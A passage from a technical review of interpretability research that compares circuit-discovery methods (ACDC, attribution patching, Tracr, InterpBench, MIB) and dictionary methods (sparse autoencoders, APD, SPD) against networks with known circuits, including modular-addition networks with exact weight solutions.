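| Swap the embeddings of the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs' weights | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of the first input's weights only | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

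Every intervention had an effect in the same direction. The networks for addition were more sensitive to noise, but they had also trained for fewer steps and started with a higher loss.

The most striking result is that replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss on both tasks, in S5 from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. This can be explained without cosets, although Stander and colleagues presented it as something that matrix multiplication does not predict. In both kinds of network, only the absolute-value half of ReLU contributes to the logits, so using |x| alone roughly doubles the useful signal and makes a network that is already right more confident.

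An intervention supports an explanation only to the extent that rival explanations predict a different result. These interventions could have refuted the coset account, so their results give it some support, but a network that adds numbers with waves passes the same tests. Stander and colleagues' observations about the weights are stronger evidence, and the formula retains them.

The 0% bound should not count heavily against the coset account either. Wu and colleagues regard a vacuous bound as only weak evidence against an explanation, because turning an informal explanation into a verifier is itself an informal step and some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stricter than necessary. The better reason to prefer their formula is that it specifies relations between neurons that the coset account does not, and that these relations hold in the networks with good bounds and fail in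 many of those without.

Even for those networks, a tight bound is not yet full understanding in ARC's sense. Wu and colleagues did not count surprise, but it can be roughly estimated. If all 120 answers were equally likely beforehand, 14,400 correct answers carry about 99,000 bits of surprise. A network with 128 neurons has about 46,000 weights. If comparing each weight with the formula narrows it to an eighth of its plausible range, each adds three bits, for a total of about 138,000. Accounting for every weight can therefore involve more surprise than testing every pair, unless training explains the regularity of the weights. There is some evidence that it does, since networks with one shared vector a tend to have lower loss and smaller weights, and training selects for both.

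## Networks with known circuits as tests of circuit discovery

Nobody has an exact weight solution for a language model, so researchers usually start with the more modest question of which parts of the model a given behaviour depends on. The search for those parts is called circuit discovery. Exact solutions can help indirectly by supplying test networks whose circuits researchers already know.

### Searching for a subgraph

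Given the text "John and Mary went shopping, and Mary gave the milk to", a language model should continue with "John". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI). To find the circuit for it, they represent the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers. An edge connects two nodes if the output of one enters the other. The circuit is a subgraph, ideally a small one, that still does the task. GPT-2 Small, a language model that many of these studies use, has about 32,900 edges in this kind of graph, far too many to test every combination.

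Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It pairs each prompt with a corrupted prompt to which the task doesn't apply, such as a sentence with three different names. Then it works backwards from the output:

1. Take one edge and replace the value it carries with its value on the corrupted prompt. This is called activation patching.
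2. Measure how far the output moves from the full model's, using the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions.
3. If the divergence grows by less than a chosen threshold, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
4. Go on to the next edge.

A higher threshold leaves a smaller circuit.

One way to judge a discovered subgraph is by its faithfulness, meaning how well it reproduces the model's behaviour when everything else is patched. But the whole network is always faithful, and a small subgraph can be faithful without being the mechanism the model normally uses. Conmy and colleagues therefore also compared ACDC's circuits with circuits that people had found by hand. They acknowledge that the circuits found by hand probably contain unnecessary edges and lack some important ones.

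*INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) later examined the IOI circuit that researchers had identified by hand in GPT-2 Small. Patching a node in the circuit changed the answer 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for a node outside it, and some outside nodes had a larger effect than some inside ones. These figures exclude the first MLP layer, which the original study had not examined and which changed 99.9% of the answers when patched. A method that found this layer would be penalized if the hand-identified circuit were used as the ground truth.

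### Two premises

A test network with a known circuit avoids this problem, because a researcher can count exactly which edges a method got right. The usual score is the AUROC, the chance that the method ranks a random edge of the true circuit above a random edge outside it. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Drawing a conclusion about language models from such a score takes two premises:

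- Researchers know the true circuit of the test network.
- Methods that do well on the test network also do well on networks trained in the ordinary way.

It is hard to build a test network that has a known circuit and also resembles a trained network. If someone sets the weights by hand, there is little doubt about the circuit, but the network may be nothing like a trained one. Ordinary training avoids that problem but leaves the circuit uncertain.

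### Compiling a program into weights

Tracr (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations match the parts of a transformer.

One of their programs computes, at each position, the fraction of symbols so far that are x. For the sequence a, x, b, x the answers are 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The program first marks every x with 1 and everything else with 0, then averages the marks up to each position. Tracr compiles it in six steps:

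1. Draw the program as a graph of operations.
2. List the values that each operation can produce.
3. Translate each operation separately into an MLP or an attention head, using a library of hand-made parts.
4. Assign the parts to layers, so that each comes after the parts it depends on.
5. Reserve separate dimensions for each variable in the vector that the layers read from and add to.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

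The compiled network has two MLPs and two attention heads but uses only one of each. Its vector has 14 dimensions, of which 12 encode the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction. The network is an exact weight solution, except that the compiler approximates some numerical functions.

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on this network, whose circuit has 10 edges, and on a compiled network that reverses a list, whose circuit has 15. They also tested subnetwork probing, which uses gradient descent to learn which nodes it can switch off. For each method, they patched activations either with values from a corrupted input or with zeros.

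| Method | Patched with | Fraction of x | Reversing a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Corrupted input | 0.679 | 0.200 |
| ACDC | Zeros | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subnetwork probing | Corrupted input | 0.525 | 0.193 |
| Subnetwork probing | Zeros | 0.829 | 0.801 |

Some of these scores are below 0.5 partly because Conmy and colleagues calculated them from a curve that they interpolated pessimistically between the circuits they had measured.

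When ACDC patched activations with zeros, it recovered both circuits perfectly at any threshold above 0, probably because the unused parts of a compiled network already output zero, so the patching doesn't change them. Language models don't have this property, and on the hand-made IOI circuit the switch to zeros lowered ACDC's score from 0.869 to 0.539. Tuning ACDC on the compiled networks would therefore have led to the worse setting for the IOI task.

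Gupta and colleagues make the same objection to compiled networks in general, because most of the weights and activations in these networks are zero. Lindner and colleagues themselves describe tests on compiled networks as a minimum bar, not a full validation.

They also tried to make the networks more realistic by training a projection that compresses the layers' shared vector into fewer dimensions, with all other weights fixed. The program for the fraction of x needed only six dimensions instead of 14. A compressed sorting network also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's (identical directions would give 1). The compiled network had a separate dimension for each position to which a number could move, while the compressed one seems to store the position as a single value. Training the projection alone was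 therefore enough to make the compiler's description of the network partly wrong.

### Training a network to have a given circuit

InterpBench keeps the compiled programs but replaces their weights with trained ones. Gupta and colleagues match each part of a compiled network to a part of a new transformer, which also has spare attention heads, and train the transformer so that each matched part computes the same thing as its counterpart.

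The transformer learns through interchange intervention training. An interchange intervention runs the network on one input but replaces the output of one part with what that part would have produced on another input. Suppose the first input is a, x, b, x and the second is x, x, x, x. If the program runs on the first input but takes its marks from the second, the marks are all 1, so it returns 1 at every position. The transformer should do the same when the output of its corresponding MLP is replaced in this way, and training penalises any difference.

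Interchange intervention training alone doesn't guarantee the intended circuit. For example, a network meant to compute 3x + 2 might do so in the assigned node while two spare nodes add 5x and −5x to the output. These terms cancel, so the output is right, and so is the effect of swapping the assigned node's value for its value on another input. Training therefore doesn't remove them. But if x = 1 and one spare node supplies the 5x it would have for x = 2, the output rises from 5 to 10. Strict interchange intervention training also swaps the spare nodes' values, and penalises the network if its output changes.

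Gupta and colleagues trained 16 such networks for their main tests. No spare node changed more than 9% of the outputs when swapped, and most changed none. In networks trained without the strict version, some spare nodes had large effects.

The strictly trained networks also resemble normally trained networks much more closely than compiled ones do. For the fraction-of-x task, Gupta and colleagues compared the distribution of weights in one MLP matrix with that in a normally trained network. The KL divergence between the two was 0.16, against 6.87 for the compiled network. They also removed the nodes that ACDC had rejected at various thresholds and measured accuracy. The strictly trained networks' accuracies had a correlation of 0.80 with those of normally trained networks, against 0.57 for compiled ones. This answers much of the objection to compiled weights, but only for small networks that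 each do one simple task.

Tests on the 16 networks revealed differences between some methods that earlier tests had not. Besides ACDC and subnetwork probing, Gupta and colleagues tested edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate, for all edges at once, the effect of patching each one. A variant with integrated gradients makes the estimate more accurate by averaging the gradient over several steps. The second column below gives the chance that ACDC scores higher than the other method when each runs on a randomly chosen network, so 0.5 means that neither tends to score higher.

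| Method compared with ACDC | Chance that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.555 | 0.099 |
| Subnetwork probing on edges | 0.541 | 0.028 |
| Subnetwork probing on nodes | 0.742 | 0.0004 |
| Plain attribution patching | 0.91 | 0.00006 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that ACDC is better than both edge and node subnetwork probing. Its advantage over edge probing is statistically significant, but the two methods perform almost equally well. ACDC more clearly beats node probing, a comparison that the tests by Conmy and colleagues had not settled.

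The poor score of plain attribution patching is harder to interpret. Gupta and colleagues noticed that their networks have very small gradients, perhaps because training continued until the networks made no errors. Small gradients would handicap a method that relies on them, so a method could fail here for a reason that doesn't apply to other networks. This counts against their claim that InterpBench is a worst-case test, in which a method that fails will also fail on large language models.

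### How much of the circuit is known

Strict training fixes the circuit only at the level of whole attention heads and MLPs. Within a head, the computation can depend on what the head attends to, what it copies, or both. Some discovery methods distinguish these possibilities, but the benchmark gives full credit for finding the right head regardless.

The circuit also depends on how one removes the rest of the network. When Gupta and colleagues set single nodes to zero instead of swapping in their values from another input, some nodes outside the circuit affected the output. In the worst case, a network that compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, half of the nodes outside the circuit each changed at least 75% of the outputs. The strict penalty allows this because such a node can add a constant, which stays the same when values are swapped. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that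 their circuits may not be entirely correct, but note that many researchers consider patching with zeros unreliable. A constant carries no information about the input, so it seems fair to leave these nodes out of the circuit, as long as the methods under test also patch with realistic values.

The original training also swapped only one spare node at a time, so a spare node that becomes active only when another one fails could avoid the penalty. To prevent this, Gupta and colleagues swapped random groups of spare nodes together for 69 networks that they added later.

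Networks that learn modular addition could allow more detailed tests of circuit discovery. They are trained in the ordinary way, and where they match the formula, the formula describes individual neurons, not just whole layers. A test could check whether a method groups the neurons by frequency, or whether it separates the neurons that add from those that memorise in Doshi and colleagues' networks. None of the benchmarks discussed here includes such a test. A network with a single hidden layer has no layers or heads to leave out, so the method would have to search over neurons. The formula would also have to be checked against each network, since not every trained network fits it.

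### Known data instead of a known circuit

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) also uses ordinary training, but its ground truth is the process that generated the training data. The process is a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between four hidden states and emits one of six symbols at each step. Small transformers learned to predict the next symbol almost as well as theoretically possible.

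The study then sorted the transformers' activations into four clusters, matched each cluster to a hidden state, and counted how often the activations moved from one cluster to another. The table shows the KL divergence between these frequencies and the true probabilities, so lower is better. The symbols reveal a lot about the hidden state in the easy version and very little in the hard version. Each figure is an average over five training runs.

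| Version | Trained network | Untrained network | Shuffled clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

In the easy version, the trained network does far better than the shuffled control, but a network with random weights does almost as well as the trained one. The random network's activations still depend on the recent symbols, which are enough to identify the state in the easy version. Beating the shuffled control therefore doesn't show that the trained network has learned the four states. Only the medium version shows a clear benefit of training.

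Interventions also tested whether the clusters matter to the network's computation. If they do, replacing an activation with one from a different cluster should change the output more than replacing it with one from the same cluster. The difference was 0.227 in the easy version, 0.072 in the medium one and 0.002 in the hard one.

Knowing the process is a weaker kind of ground truth than knowing the circuit. The ideal predictor tracks the probabilities of all four states rather than a single state, so a network could predict perfectly without four distinct internal states. A low score may then mean that the clustering failed or that the network has no such states. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* therefore treats its results as evidence for or against a useful approximation, not as a recovery of the network's full computation.

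### More than one right answer

A more basic difficulty is that a network may have several circuits that are equally faithful. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a small example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that are each 0 or 1. Six nodes compute the following values:

| Node | v₁ | v₂ | v₃ | v₄ | v₅ | v₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | x₂ | x₁ | x₁ | x₁ ⊕ x₂ | x₁ ⊕ x₂ | 0 |

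The symbol ⊕ stands for exclusive or, which gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. The network combines all six values with ⊕. Equal values cancel in pairs, so the output is always x₂.

The node v₁ alone gives the same output as the full network on every input. So does the pair v₂ and v₄, because x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂, though neither node is enough on its own. In total, 16 of the 64 possible subsets of nodes reproduce the network exactly, so measuring faithfulness cannot distinguish between them.

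The smallest circuit is v₁ alone, but a search that removes one node at a time doesn't find it. Starting from all six nodes, the search can remove v₆. After that, removing any single node changes the output, so the search stops with five nodes. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four levels of minimality and prove which of them various algorithms reach. Removing nodes one at a time until no more can be removed doesn't rule out that a group of the remaining nodes could be removed together.

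Strict interchange training avoids this ambiguity in its own test networks. If the intended circuit were v₁ alone, swapping v₂ would change the output, and the training would penalise that change. The networks that pass therefore have little redundancy of this kind, so we can be more confident that their circuits are known. But they are also less typical if ordinary networks are redundant. Gupta and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 Small is redundant on IOI, because patching most single nodes there has so little effect. Since the test networks have little redundancy, a method's score on InterpBench does not show which circuit it would return when several are right, or whether it would return the same one twice.

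### From test networks to language models

Comparing how methods rank on both kinds of network can test the premise that success carries over. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) made this comparison possible with *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. It covers four language models and, for IOI, adds a network that they trained, as in InterpBench, to have a known circuit.

On the language models, they have to rely on faithfulness. They define it as the share of the model's performance that the circuit recovers:

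f = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(full model) − m(empty circuit))

Here m is the difference between the logits of the correct answers to the original and altered prompts. In the empty circuit, every part of the model is patched. A circuit with f = 1 performs like the full model. Mueller and colleagues measure f for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and calculate the area between the curve and the line f = 1, where 0 is best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition based on the benchmark, also describes scoring by area across circuit sizes, so that no method gains from a lucky choice of threshold.

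The table gives some of the results for IOI.

| Method | Known circuit, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 Small, area (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5, area (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching, altered prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Attribution patching, average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
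| Attribution patching with integrated gradients on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Attribution patching with integrated gradients does well everywhere and beat the plain version on InterpBench, which gives the premise some support. Exact patching, which measures the effect of every edge separately instead of estimating it, is the best method on GPT-2 Small but does worse than random scores on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons for these uneven results. The method is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and the effects of single edges may not predict the effect of removing many at once. ACDC also patches edges exactly, but it keeps earlier deletions in place while it tests the next edge, which may be why it did well on InterpBench.

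Across the ten methods that Mueller and colleagues tested on these three networks, the rank correlation between the known circuit and GPT-2 Small is about 0. The correlation between the known circuit and Qwen-2.5 is about 0.65, compared with about 0.47 between the two language models. The ranking on the test network thus predicts the ranking on Qwen-2.5 at least as well as the ranking on GPT-2 Small does. But these figures are very uncertain because they come from only ten methods and one known circuit, and exact patching alone accounts for much of the disagreement.

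Part of the disagreement may also come from how circuits are scored. On GPT-2 Small, attribution patching does much better with values from an altered prompt (0.03) than with average activations (0.29). Mueller and colleagues expected this because the benchmark also uses altered prompts to remove everything outside the circuit, so the search resembles the evaluation. On the known circuit, where the score depends only on finding the right edges, average activations do slightly better. The advantage of altered prompts on GPT-2 Small may therefore come more from how the benchmark measures faithfulness than from finding the mechanism more accurately. Measuring faithfulness on the known circuit too would help settle this by showing whether the most faithful circuits are also the most correct.

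## Networks with known features as tests of dictionary methods

Circuit discovery treats an attention head or an MLP layer as a single unit, although its output vector can carry several pieces of information. Dictionary methods try to separate these pieces, called features, but nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check the results against. For a network that does modular addition, the exact solution comes closer to such a list, because it specifies which waves the network contains and which neurons use them.

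### Splitting activations and splitting weights

The most common dictionary method is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on another network's activations. It works in two steps:

1. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer list of numbers, f = ReLU(Wx + b). Each number is the value of one latent, and most of them should be zero.
2. The decoder multiplies each latent's value by that latent's direction, a vector of length 1, and adds up the results to give a reconstruction x̂.

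Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …). The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, the second rewards sparsity, and λ sets the balance. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) explains that the method rests on the hypothesis that each feature is a single direction and an activation is a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, with no negative coefficients. The dictionary can contain more directions than the activation has dimensions. Storing features in this way is called superposition.

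Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights instead of its activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, January 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). APD looks for components that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed on any one input. Each component should also be simple, meaning that it spans few layers and its matrices have low rank. A rank-one matrix reads one direction and writes one direction. For each batch of inputs, APD uses gradients to estimate which components matter most, keeps a fixed number of them, and trains those to reproduce the network's output.

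This method assumes that different inputs use different parts of the weights. A component can have a rank above one, so a feature doesn't have to be a single direction.

APD takes a lot of compute and is sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) proposed SPD, a method that needs less compute and splits each weight matrix into pieces of rank one. For each piece and input, a small network predicts an importance g between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies each piece by a random number between g and 1 and penalises any change in the output. A piece with g = 1 stays at full strength, while one with g = 0 can be scaled to any strength between 0 and 1, so it avoids the penalty only if scaling it doesn't change the output. A further penalty pushes the importances towards zero.

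### A circle in a dictionary of single directions

A circle spans two dimensions, so no single direction in a dictionary can represent it. The coefficients cannot be negative, so two directions cover only the wedge between them. Four directions spaced 90 degrees apart can reach every point. Two of them carry the positive and negative parts of cos θ, and the other two do the same for sin θ.

Adding more directions reduces the sparsity penalty, even though this reconstruction is already perfect. On a circle of radius 1, a point on one of the directions needs a single coefficient of 1, while a point between two directions needs two coefficients that add up to more than 1. With n evenly spaced directions, the average total is tan(π/n) / (π/n).

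| Directions | 3 | 4 | 8 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average sum of coefficients | 1.65 | 1.27 | 1.05 | 1.01 |

The penalty is therefore lower for a dictionary with many directions along the rim, each used for a short arc. None of these directions is more basic than the others, since rotating the whole set gives an equally good dictionary.

This calculation assumes ideal coefficients, which a single ReLU layer can only approximate. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents on points from a circle, and the latents did tile the circle. Adding latents kept lowering the loss slightly until there were dozens of them.

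An SAE might use up its latents on a few common circles and miss rarer features. In a model of this problem, the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a feature with n latents is proportional to n^−β. If β is smaller than α, adding latents to common features reduces the loss more than finding rare ones. In one simulation where only the most common feature could be tiled, an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

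When the distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss instead stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, which is four for a circle. This is probably because a latent needs a threshold to restrict its firing to a short arc, and no single threshold works at every radius. A threshold that makes a latent fire within 15 degrees of its direction at radius 1 makes it fire within 61 degrees at radius 2 and not at all at radius 0.5. Michaud and colleagues think that varying distances are more realistic, but they leave open whether SAEs for language models waste latents in this way.

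Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, tested SAEs on several shapes at once. They placed known curves and surfaces in a 128-dimensional space, added a few of them together to make each synthetic activation, and trained SAEs with 512 latents. They call a shape captured if a small, fixed group of latents reconstructs all of it. The SAEs captured shapes best when about four latents could be active at a time. Unrelated shapes shared latents when the limit was lower, and many redundant latents fired at each point when it was higher, which they call dilution.

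Even outside the best range, the true shapes could be recovered afterwards by grouping latents based on statistics of which ones fire together and which exclude each other. This suggests that an SAE often preserves a circle but spreads it over latents that are hard to interpret individually.

### The circles in a network that adds

For each frequency w, the exact solution places the number n on a circle at the point (cos wn, sin wn). A neuron's input weight for n, cos(wn + φ), is that point's coordinate along a direction set by the phase φ. A perfect dictionary would return one plane per frequency, and a researcher could check each plane against the neurons and their known phases.

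There are two reasons to expect an SAE to miss these planes. One is that the circles have a constant radius, which favours tiling. The other, more serious reason is that the frequencies are not sparse, because every number has a point on every circle. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues analyzed uses five frequencies, so the relevant part of a number's embedding consists of five points, one on each of five circles. If each circle has radius 1, all of these dictionaries reconstruct the 113 numbers perfectly:

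| Dictionary | Latents | Active for each number | Average sum of coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four directions per circle | 20 | up to 10 | 6.4 |
| One direction per number on each circle | 565 | 5 | 5.0 |
| One direction per number, for all circles together | 113 | 1 | 2.2 |

The dictionary that best matches the formula has the highest penalty. The last dictionary has the lowest possible penalty, because the coefficients of directions of length 1 always add up to at least the length of the vector they reconstruct. An SAE with at least 113 latents would therefore reach its lowest loss by giving each number its own latent. All the latents would be easy to interpret ("the input is 37"), but the dictionary would only turn the embedding back into one-hot vectors.

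The circles are even harder to find when every frequency is present. In the 18-neuron network for p = 5, the input weights for the first number form five vectors, one for each value. These vectors are all the same distance apart (4.74), as one-hot vectors are. An SAE's loss depends only on lengths and angles, so it is the same for these vectors as for one-hot vectors of the same length after subtracting their mean. The frequencies matter only because each neuron squares a sum for a single frequency.

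Parameter decomposition takes the neurons into account, but it would probably also return the input numbers rather than the frequencies. The 18-neuron network has ten columns of input weights, five for each of the two input numbers, and any input uses only two of them. Splitting the matrix by frequency gives eight pieces of rank one, a cosine and a sine for each frequency and each input number, and most inputs need all eight. A method that minimises the number of active pieces should therefore return the columns.

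These predictions concern the best possible solutions, which training may not reach. Published experiments that could test them are hard to find. None seems to apply a dictionary method or parameter decomposition to a network for modular addition, though some may exist. *Interactions between crosscoder features* applies crosscoders to a model that writes stories. The closest case may be Braun and colleagues' test of APD on a network with hand-set weights that computes a gated trigonometric function.

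The missing experiment would be easy to run on a network that someone has already checked against the formula. If the dictionary had one latent per number, grouping latents by how they fire, as Bhalla and colleagues do, would probably not recover the five circles. No two of the latents would fire together, so their statistics would indicate a single group of 113. A Fourier transform of the latents' directions would still reveal the five frequencies, but Nanda and colleagues applied that transform directly to the embedding matrix, so the dictionary would have saved them no work.

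### Toy models scored against a known answer

The simplest tests of SAEs use synthetic activations made from known directions. *SAGE* (Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work of this kind, in which a basic SAE separated features in superposition. It also describes tests on networks that play chess or Othello, which check whether the latents reveal the state of the board. Researchers know the true features of the synthetic activations. They also know the state of the board, but a network can play well without storing it in the form they chose.

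Parameter decomposition needs a whole network with known parts. Both methods started with a toy model that squeezes sparse inputs through a narrow layer and reconstructs them:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

With five inputs and a layer of two dimensions, the five columns of W can form a regular pentagon. Neighbouring columns interfere, but the bias and the ReLU remove most of the interference. If only one input is active, the network needs only the matching column, so the correct decomposition has one component per column. An ordinary singular value decomposition could not find these five components, because it finds at most two in a matrix with two rows.

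The table compares the columns with the best-matching components that each method found. A perfect result would be 1 for both measures.

| Toy model | Method | Cosine similarity | Ratio of lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs, 2 dimensions | APD | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| 5 inputs, 2 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 inputs, 10 dimensions | APD | 0.996 | 0.935 |
| 40 inputs, 10 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 1.010 |

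APD found the right directions but made the components about 7% to 11% too short. It was also brittle in the smaller model, where it worked only after Braun and colleagues changed how they calculated attributions. SPD corrected the lengths and needed less tuning.

Bushnaq and colleagues then made the task harder by inserting an identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, into the middle of the network. A dictionary method could keep splitting such a layer into finer features. Parameter decomposition should prevent this because its pieces have to add up to the original weights. In the smaller model, SPD found the five columns, plus two pieces that together form the identity matrix, as expected. APD did not find the right components.

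SPD's results are good, but the correct answer in this test was a list of columns that each serve one input. Minimality favours the same kind of answer in a network for modular addition, so a perfect score on this test is no evidence that SPD would find the waves in that network.

### When the known answer changes

In another toy model, a network with 50 neurons computes 100 functions, one for each input, of the form y = x + ReLU(x). Several neurons contribute to each function, and each neuron contributes to several functions. Both methods split the MLP's input matrix into one component per function, but some of APD's components also contained part of a second function.

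The two methods decomposed the output matrix differently. APD split it into roughly one component per function. SPD split it into 50 pieces that were nearly all needed at once, which Bushnaq and colleagues interpret as a single component of rank 50. They were at first unsure which result was right, but now think APD's was wrong because the number of active components was badly chosen. Their main evidence is that SPD matches the neurons' contributions more closely and has no mixed components.

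That is reasonable evidence, but it means SPD helped determine the answer it was then scored against. The designers knew which functions the network had to compute, but they had to infer how the computation was distributed across the trained weights. This test therefore has a weaker ground truth than the exact solution for modular addition, which specifies every weight. The columns in the first toy model provide a ground truth of intermediate strength. The argument for them is strong, but Braun and colleagues call them only reasonable candidates for the true mechanisms.

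The result also depends on how heavily SPD penalises importance. If the penalty is too weak, one input activates many pieces of the input matrix. If it is too strong, SPD splits the output matrix into about 100 pieces, much as APD does. The importances then also fall well below 1 and the reconstruction gets worse, which are warning signs that don't require a known answer. Still, choosing the right penalty is much easier when one knows how many components to expect.

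SPD also worked when Bushnaq and colleagues spread the neurons over two or three layers, although in the two-layer model it slightly overestimated the neurons' contributions, for reasons they could not explain. Each piece SPD finds lies within a single matrix, so someone still has to group the pieces that belong together. In the toy models, the grouping is obvious because the answer is known.

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) extended SPD to a transformer with two layers and one attention head in each. The transformer's task is to find an earlier copy of a marker and output the symbol that followed it. In the expected solution, the first head records at each position which symbol came before it, and the second head uses this to find the symbol that followed the marker.

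An attention head computes what to look for, what each position offers and what to copy, using a separate matrix for each. For five of the six matrices, SPD needed only one piece each. For the sixth, which the second head uses to copy the answer, it used 11 pieces, with about five active at a time. Christensen and Smith believe that the network needs several pieces there to tell 128 symbols apart. The pieces were active at the expected positions, but the first head's attention pattern did not closely match the original. Christensen and Smith acknowledge that ground truth is hard to establish even for toy transformers, and that their evidence comes largely from ablation.

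### Labelled prompts as a substitute for ground truth

The best substitute so far for true features in a language model is a dictionary that people build from labels. Makelov and colleagues built one for the IOI task in GPT-2 Small. They described each sentence by three attributes: the name that occurs once, the name that occurs twice, and which of them comes first. The dictionary has one vector for each value of each attribute, and it reconstructs an activation as the average activation plus the three vectors that apply.

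They then compared this dictionary with SAEs in three ways:

- Does the model still do the task when reconstructions replace its activations, and does removing the reconstructions harm it?
- How many features must one change to make the model behave as if, for example, the sentence contained a different name?
- Do individual features correspond to the attributes?

The labelled dictionary did well on all three. The SAEs contained interpretable features but were worse for controlling the model. SAEs trained only on IOI sentences needed fewer changes than those trained on general text.

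Makelov and colleagues also found two failures in the SAEs they trained on IOI sentences. When two attributes were present at slightly different strengths, an SAE tended to learn only the stronger one. It also split attributes with two possible values into many features with no clear meaning. Both failures also occurred in toy models, so they are less likely to be peculiar to GPT-2.

Venhoff and colleagues extended the approach to other tasks and to models as large as Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion weights. They used attribution patching to find where a model processes each attribute, whereas Makelov and colleagues had relied on the IOI circuit, which was found by hand. This makes the test much easier to apply, but mistakes in circuit discovery can affect the features used as the standard.

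The exact solution shows that a labelled dictionary could pass all three tests without containing the features that explain a computation. In a two-layer network for modular addition, the neurons' inputs are the sum of a vector for the first number and a vector for the second. A dictionary of these vectors, each labelled with its number, reconstructs the inputs perfectly. Swapping one vector for another changes the answer exactly as changing the number would, and every feature has an obvious meaning. But the dictionary only lists the input weights and does not explain how the network adds.

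Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that their chosen attributes might differ from the concepts the model uses, but defend the choice on the grounds that people want to understand and control these attributes. This is a good reason to use labelled dictionaries to judge whether an SAE is useful, but a weaker reason to call the dictionaries' contents the true features.

### What a pass or a failure means

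As with circuits, a score on a toy model supports a conclusion about language models only if the answer is known and the method behaves similarly on both. Most of these toy models have independent, sparse inputs, each with its own direction. Passing the test therefore shows that training can find the features when the method's assumptions hold, but not that those assumptions hold in a language model. For some features they probably don't. Bhalla and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B represents the days of the week in a cycle and colours on a curved surface, and that moving along such shapes changes the model's predictions smoothly.

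If a method fails on a toy model that meets its assumptions, the failure is stronger evidence against the method, though the cause may only be a poor setting, as Bushnaq and colleagues suspect for APD's output matrix. A failure on modular addition would have to be interpreted differently, because the frequencies violate the sparsity assumption.

If researchers know the features exactly, they can distinguish these cases by calculating the loss of the correct answer. If it is lower than the trained dictionary's loss, the training is at fault, and better settings may help. If it is higher, another description has a lower loss than the correct one, and better training would only move the dictionary further from the correct one. For the five circles of Nanda and colleagues' transformer, the penalties are 6.4 for the planes and 2.2 for the list of numbers, so the problem would lie in the SAE's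 loss function.

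## What exact solutions predict about training runs not yet seen

In all the comparisons so far, someone had already trained the network when the formula came in. A harder test is to commit to a claim before training starts. Papers on modular addition often run together three things that "the theory predicts":

- An explanation after the fact accounts for a result that is already known.
- A prediction of the final weights states what structure, or what values, a new run will end with.
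- A prediction of the course states what will happen during the run, in which order and when.

Gromov's formula alone supports only conditional predictions. If a two-layer network with squaring neurons adds correctly and each list of weights is a single wave, then φ₃ must be close to φ₁ + φ₂ in most neurons. The formula does not predict whether training will produce single waves.

| Question about a new run | What an answer requires |
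|---|---|
| If the neurons carry single waves, do their phases match? | The formula |
| Will the neurons carry single waves? | A theory of training |
| Which frequency will a given neuron end up with? | A theory of training and the neuron's starting weights |
| When will features appear, and in what order? | A theory of training, the data and the training settings |

### Waves in new architectures

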